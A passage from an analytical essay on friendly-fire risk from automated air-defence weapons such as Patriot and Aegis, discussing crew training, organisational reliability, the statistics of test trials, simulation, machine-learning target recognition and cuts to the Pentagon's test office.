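A supporter of Perrow could point to how unrelated events combined. A helicopter needed to land, a radar aircraft had a fault, the Houthis attacked early, and a tanker was returning to the carrier while the cruiser's crew was looking for missiles. Nobody would have planned an exercise with that combination. The missiles also flew faster than the warnings could spread through the group.

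But the most important failures were easy to understand. The IFF and Link 16 problems had lasted for weeks, and the group knew how little the cruiser had trained with it. Navy officials insisted that all four major mishaps on the deployment were preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). If they are right, the *Gettysburg* case is better evidence of neglected maintenance and practice than of an accident that no organisation could have avoided.

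Almost any accident looks preventable once investigators know which signals mattered. A ship in combat may have dozens of faults, and the captain has to guess which ones are dangerous. But the failure of the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft was obviously dangerous, even without hindsight, for a ship that might have to fire near its own carrier.

### Hawley's conditions for prudent use

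Hawley does not think better crews are enough. He sets three conditions for using such a system prudently, and in 2017 he judged how far the Army had met them.

Users must accept that the system can be wrong. They should learn to trust it gradually, through experience, and only in particular situations. A crew might reasonably rely on Patriot to recognise a ballistic missile but check much more carefully when it reports an anti-radiation missile near a friendly air corridor. After 2003, the Army made more progress on this condition than on any other.

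Users also need expertise, which Hawley thinks comes from hands-on practice with difficult cases that stretch their understanding of the system. The Army's reforms after 2003 were mostly additions to old courses. It did not substantially lengthen the training of individuals or units, or adopt the new approaches that specialists had recommended. Under its normal personnel practices, operators still moved on before they became proficient.

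Hawley doubts that more simulator sessions would be enough. Crews are most needed in extreme situations, which are the hardest to reproduce because instructors can only rehearse what somebody has imagined. Much like the software, operators who have memorised a set of drills perform well until something happens that the drills did not include.

Hawley's remaining condition is that developers try out designs early with expert users, which Ding also proposes as a remedy for the waterfall method's faults. In 2017 Hawley reported no real progress on this condition, because he saw the waterfall method continuing with Patriot and in the programmes for its successors. Battery commanders could not fix this, since the people who buy the weapon make these decisions.

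Hawley's assessment has limits as evidence. He gives no course lengths or test scores from before and after the reforms, and he had a stake in the recommendations that the Army did not carry out. The assessment also describes the Army of 2017, not the present one. But he credits the Army where he thinks it improved, which makes his complaints about the rest more believable.

Hawley reports that in 2017 the Air Force still held the authority over Patriot's shots that it had taken after White's death. If commanders had been confident that better training had solved the problem, they could have returned that authority to the batteries. They may have had other reasons to keep it, such as coordinating a crowded sky, but their choice suggests that they did not regard training as a complete substitute for an outside check.

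### How long good organisation lasts

Aircraft carriers are the best-known example of a high-reliability organisation, an idea researchers developed by studying how carrier crews launch and land jets in a small and dangerous space. Yet during its deployment the *Truman* lost an F/A-18 on 6 May 2025, when one of the cables that stop landing aircraft failed. The investigators blamed a faulty part, but also poor maintenance, too few people, limited knowledge and insufficient training. Sailors had missed problems that routine inspections should have revealed.

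Eight days earlier, another F/A-18 had rolled off the carrier as the ship turned to avoid a missile. The jet's brakes had failed, and poor communication between parts of the ship contributed to the accident. In February the carrier had collided with a merchant vessel near Egypt, which investigators compared with the two destroyer collisions that killed 17 sailors in 2017. After those deaths, the Navy had promised to deal with overwork, lack of sleep and inadequate training. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had learned from the 2017 collisions, but he also said that 18,000 posts at sea were vacant.

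The *Truman*'s bad deployment suggests that high reliability describes how an organisation is working at a particular time, and that it can lapse. The Army's experience with Patriot was similar. After the system's apparent success in 1991, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training, and the shootdowns came in the next major war. One bad deployment does not disprove the research on carriers, however. The *Truman* was under attack for much of the time, and its crew resumed flying within hours of the cable failure, which is impressive.

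Training and organisation can reduce the risk of these accidents, probably by a lot, but they cannot remove it, and the protection lasts only while crews are rested, practised and properly equipped. War tends to keep people awake, separate ships that have trained together, and wear out equipment while leaving little time to repair it. A force that was safe when it left port may not be safe three months later, even if the weapon and its rules are the same.

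Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the carrier group from the state of its equipment and its crews' proficiency. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives, but they will not help much if commanders do not notice when a ship's readiness has declined.

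Commanders could also link permission to fire to the ship's condition. For instance, when a ship's IFF is unreliable, they could require confirmation from another ship before it fires at a track near the carrier's landing path. That check might have saved the F/A-18, but it would also use up some of the few seconds available to respond to a real cruise missile.

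## Whether testing can find the faults before the weapon is used

Crews lose their skills over time, but a fault that engineers remove before a weapon enters service usually stays removed. All three camps therefore want testing. People who want to fix the faults need tests that reveal them, while anyone who would rely on the machine also needs tests to show that few faults remain. Showing that few remain is much harder when the errors are rare.

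### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a weapon mistakes a friendly aircraft for a target with probability p each time it meets one, and that each meeting is independent of the others. The chance of n meetings without a mistake is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of about

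3 / n.

To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without an error. A test range that ran 20 live trials every working day would take six years to complete them. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, we would expect four shootdowns in 40,000 friendly flights, twice as many as Patriot caused in 2003.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim to about 47,000. If engineers then repair the fault, they have changed the weapon, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again.

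Finding a fault takes far fewer trials than proving that faults are rare, because testers can choose the hardest cases. If a battery misclassifies one in ten jets that descend towards it with a dead transponder, 30 trials of that situation have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the fault. A thousand trials of ordinary flights would have about a one-in-ten chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights.

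*Machine Failing* reports that operational tests before the war had revealed that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado case is therefore poor evidence that testing cannot find such faults. But commanders cannot tell from targeted trials how often the fault will matter unless they also know how many jets will approach a battery in a way that triggers it.

### Patriot's error rate in 2003

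Patriot's record in Iraq can look terrible or excellent depending on what the two mistaken shootdowns are divided by. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries had detected all of them, there would have been about 2.5 million detections of friendly aircraft.

| Two shootdowns out of | Rate | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
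| 11 engagements | 18% | 2% to 52% | When a crew fires, how likely is the target to be friendly? |
| 41,000 flights | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 | How dangerous is Patriot to one friendly flight? |
| 2.5 million possible sightings | About 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 | How often does one battery's sighting of a friendly aircraft end in a shootdown? |

The first rate matters to an officer deciding whether to approve a launch, but it depends heavily on how many enemy missiles are in the air. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the friendly-fire rate would have been 0.2 per cent with the same software. The 18 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to a war with heavy missile attacks. It is also very imprecise because it is based on only 11 engagements.

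Pilots and route planners need the second rate. It probably understates the danger near a battery, because many of the 41,000 flights must have gone nowhere near one. The third rate is the closest measure of the system's reliability, but it excludes any wrong label that did not lead to a launch.

Showing in advance that Patriot would shoot down fewer than 1 in 20,500 friendly flights would have taken more than 60,000 trials without a single friendly aircraft shot down. The Army could not have afforded that many, so Patriot could have passed every test it was given and still have killed three airmen in a month.

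### What simulation adds and what it misses

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and that simulation can fill some of the gaps. A computer can simulate thousands of jets flying past a battery overnight and combine them with a missile attack that would be too dangerous to stage.

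Simulated trials count towards the 30,000 only if the simulation behaves like a real war. Otherwise, a million runs without a failure show only that the weapon works in the simulation. A simulation in which friendly transponders never fail would not reproduce the Tornado accident. If interference between several radars caused the false track in the F/A-18 case, a simulation of one battery would not reproduce it.

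Programmers also have to think of a situation before they can simulate it. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters flying across the Pacific lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they reached the International Date Line. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, suggests that the software could not handle the change of date. Simulating that crossing would have been easy, but apparently nobody tried. The jets got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault.

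DOT&E wants testers to keep comparing a simulation's predictions with the results of physical tests. This is the right check, but it works best for common situations. For the rare combinations of circumstances that worry commanders most, there may be no physical test results to compare with the predictions.

The calculation of 30,000 trials holds only if dangerous situations turn up by chance, but an enemy who discovers one can create it on purpose. An error that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary flights could then occur every time the enemy uses the right jamming signal or decoy. For this reason Wood, who strongly supports testing, admits that it is "never really complete".

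The United States put Patriot and Aegis into service without fully testing them against such tactics. GAO warned in 1983 that the armed forces would deploy both systems before demonstrating what they could do in representative combat conditions. Testers had no simulator for some enemy radar jammers.

Five years later, GAO examined the operational tests of six weapons, including the Aegis system for a new class of destroyer, and Chelimsky (1988) presented the results to Congress in *Weapons Testing*. All six tests had significant weaknesses in how hard they pushed the equipment. Some included too little jamming or none, and some targets were slower, higher or less manoeuvrable than real ones would be. Four of the six tests used unusually skilled operators ("golden crews"). Chelimsky concluded that the tests made the weapons look better than they would be in combat.

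Some crews also knew too much about the attacks in advance. According to *Machine Failing*, threats in the Aegis tests could come only from a predictable area, and the crew knew an attack was about to start when aircraft left the test area. Sailors could work out the direction, timing and type of attack. GAO finished its fieldwork in March 1988, four months before the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, so hindsight did not influence these findings.

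GAO mainly asked whether the weapons would defeat an enemy, but predictable tests can also hide friendly-fire problems. A crew that knows when the attack will begin has no reason to wonder whether a sudden warning is false. If nearly everything in the sky is a target, a weapon that fires at everything will still score well.

GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* accepted that some gaps in testing were unavoidable, because limits of time, money and safety prevent testers from trying everything. But it also found that analysts had discarded valid data and lowered the standard after collecting the results. In four of the six cases, the service that ran the test reported that the weapon had met a requirement when it had not, a problem that more trials would not have solved.

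The findings are nearly 40 years old, and test methods have improved since. But Hawley observed in 2017 that Patriot's errors reappeared when tests departed from the script, which suggests that surprise is still useful. An inexpensive improvement would be to add friendly aircraft with broken transponders to an exercise without warning the crew.

### Weapons that learn from examples

Older systems such as Patriot and Aegis follow rules that programmers wrote. Newer target-recognition software often uses machine learning, in which a program adjusts a very large number of internal values until it gives the right answers on training examples. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in a 2026 policy paper that this difference is fundamental to safety. Engineers can trace a failure in the older software to the rule responsible, but a learned system may have no faulty rule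 to find. Its accuracy can also fall sharply, without warning, in conditions unlike those of its training. For example, the group says, a model trained on aerial images of Houston would do badly over Russia or Germany.

The contrast with older software is slightly overstated, since Patriot's mistake about the Tornado came from overly broad criteria, not a faulty line of code. But the RAF board could identify those criteria. If a learned system had made the same mistake, engineers might have been able to list its errors without finding their cause.

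Engineers usually retrain the system with more examples of whatever it got wrong. Retraining can introduce new errors because the same internal values affect many judgements. Adjusting them to recognise a descending Tornado could change how the system labels a cruise missile. At Dhahran, by contrast, programmers could correct the clock calculation without changing the rules for identifying aircraft.

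Testers can check for such side effects by rerunning every old test after each retraining, which takes little effort if they have recorded the data. This catches new errors only in situations the old tests cover. If the training changes enough, earlier trials that found no faults are weak evidence about the new version.

Testing is also difficult because conditions vary so widely. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) surveys software that identifies objects in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from a moving aircraft or satellite. According to the survey, such software should cope with new types of target, unfamiliar imaging conditions, different sensors, partly hidden objects, electronic jamming and inputs designed to fool it.

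Testing a weapon against ten types of target from eight angles, over five kinds of terrain, with four sensor settings and three levels of jamming, would involve 4,800 combinations. Thirty trials of each would take 144,000 trials and, even if the weapon made no errors, would show only that the error rate in any one combination was probably below 10 per cent. Testers can reduce the number by varying several conditions at once and estimating the effect of each, a method that DOT&E recommends. But the method works best when performance changes gradually, and it can miss a failure that appears only in one unusual combination.

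One possible safeguard is an alarm that detects unfamiliar inputs and passes them to an operator. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) examined this idea at US Navy and Air Force laboratories in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, using simulated and real radar images. They found that how well a system's internal values revealed unfamiliar data could not be used as a measure of how accurately the system classified the images.

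A system could treat an image as familiar and still get it wrong, which matters because testers may be tempted to use such an alarm instead of measuring accuracy in each new setting. The alarms could still catch some of the mistakes. The experiment used radar images, not a missile battery's tracks, so it does not give an error rate for any air defence weapon.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it doubted that the armed forces were testing their weapons realistically. The services still run the tests, while the office oversees them and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. GAO's 1988 findings show why an outside check is useful, but they also show its limits, because the office already existed when those six tests took place.

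On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports the size of the cuts from a GAO audit:

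| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered; 45 by September 2025 |
| Weapons programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

The list is shorter partly because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended, not only because of the cuts. Even with fewer programmes, the number per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. This comparison is rough because the staffing totals include administrators and leave out military officers.

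GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that some staff who remained after the office's cuts now oversee weapons in fields they do not know well, such as electronic warfare, which includes jamming. These staff told GAO that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO identified no weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed because of the cuts, but such a fault might take years to appear.

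In February 2026 the office was also overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a faster Pentagon route that skips some of the usual steps. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but with fewer people the independent office will find it harder to check that the tests are good enough.

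Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers waiting for a counter-drone weapon are in danger while testers work, and a weapon with a known weakness may be better than none. This is a good reason to shorten a test of whether the weapon hits drones, but a weaker reason to skip a test of whether it hits friendly aircraft, because the people in those aircraft did not choose to accept the danger.

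Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 two members of Congress complained that the office had removed its public reports from its website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said that enemies could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is plausible, though much of the material had been public for years. The change makes it harder to persuade the public to trust tested machines more than operators, because outsiders can no longer read the office's assessment of the tests.

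DOT&E's plans are more promising than its staffing. It wants to combine results from contractors' tests, military tests and early use in the field, and to build diagnostics into software so that problems show up sooner. GAO has separately recommended testing in repeated rounds, involving testers earlier, getting continuing advice from users, and using digital twins, which are computer models kept up to date with data from the real system. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. All of this work requires staff who can tell whether a model matches the real weapon.

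### When testing can be enough

Supporters of testing can reply that nobody has to prove a weapon safe for every possible use. The number of trials needed depends on how often the weapon will meet a friendly aircraft while it is free to fire. If that will happen N times, and commanders will accept an expected m mistaken attacks, the number of clean trials needed is about

3 × N / m.

For 41,000 friendly flights and one expected shootdown, this comes to 123,000 trials. If a ship switched on automatic fire only during a warned missile attack, in airspace that friendly aircraft had orders to avoid, perhaps 50 would stray into range over the weapon's service life. Even if commanders demanded an expected total of 0.05 shootdowns, a standard 20 times as strict, 3,000 clean trials would be enough. Good simulations and some live tests could plausibly supply that many.

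Narrow conditions of use therefore make testing more manageable as well as limiting the harm from a fault. A later Army manual sets one such condition, allowing crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Crews may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. This rule protects an aircraft only if the computer labels it correctly, so a limit on place or time is easier to test.

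Armed forces can also collect trials after deploying a weapon but before letting it fire by itself. The weapon's computer labels every track while the launchers stay disconnected, and analysts compare the labels with the known positions of friendly aircraft. The coalition's flights in 2003 could have provided up to 41,000 such trials in a month, more than the 30,000 in the first example. Analysts would also learn from every wrong label, not only the few that ended in a shootdown.

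Those trials would not all be independent, since hundreds of jets flew the same corridors. Many jets also passed out of range. Someone would also have to act on the recordings in time, which the Army failed to do at Dhahran. Still, such a staged introduction would probably have exposed Patriot's problem with descending aircraft at little risk to pilots. It could work for learned systems too, if engineers repeat it after retraining and whenever the weapon is moved to an unfamiliar area.

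The standard of proof also depends on how well people do the same task. Cummings proposes a certificate based on whether the machine is significantly better than they are. If trained crews make one mistaken attack in 1,000 encounters, about 3,000 trials without a mistaken attack would be enough to show that the machine does better. But testers would first have to measure the crews' error rate under the same conditions.

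A ship's gun that fires at fast, low missiles in cleared airspace comes closest to meeting these conditions. A battery guarding an air base is a much harder case, because friendly jets must keep flying near it and the enemy decides when to attack and what jamming to use. Recordings made in peacetime contain none of that jamming. Commanders could keep requiring operators to approve each shot for the first days of a war and check the computer's proposals against known friendly flights, but only if the enemy's missiles arrive slowly enough for the operators to keep up.
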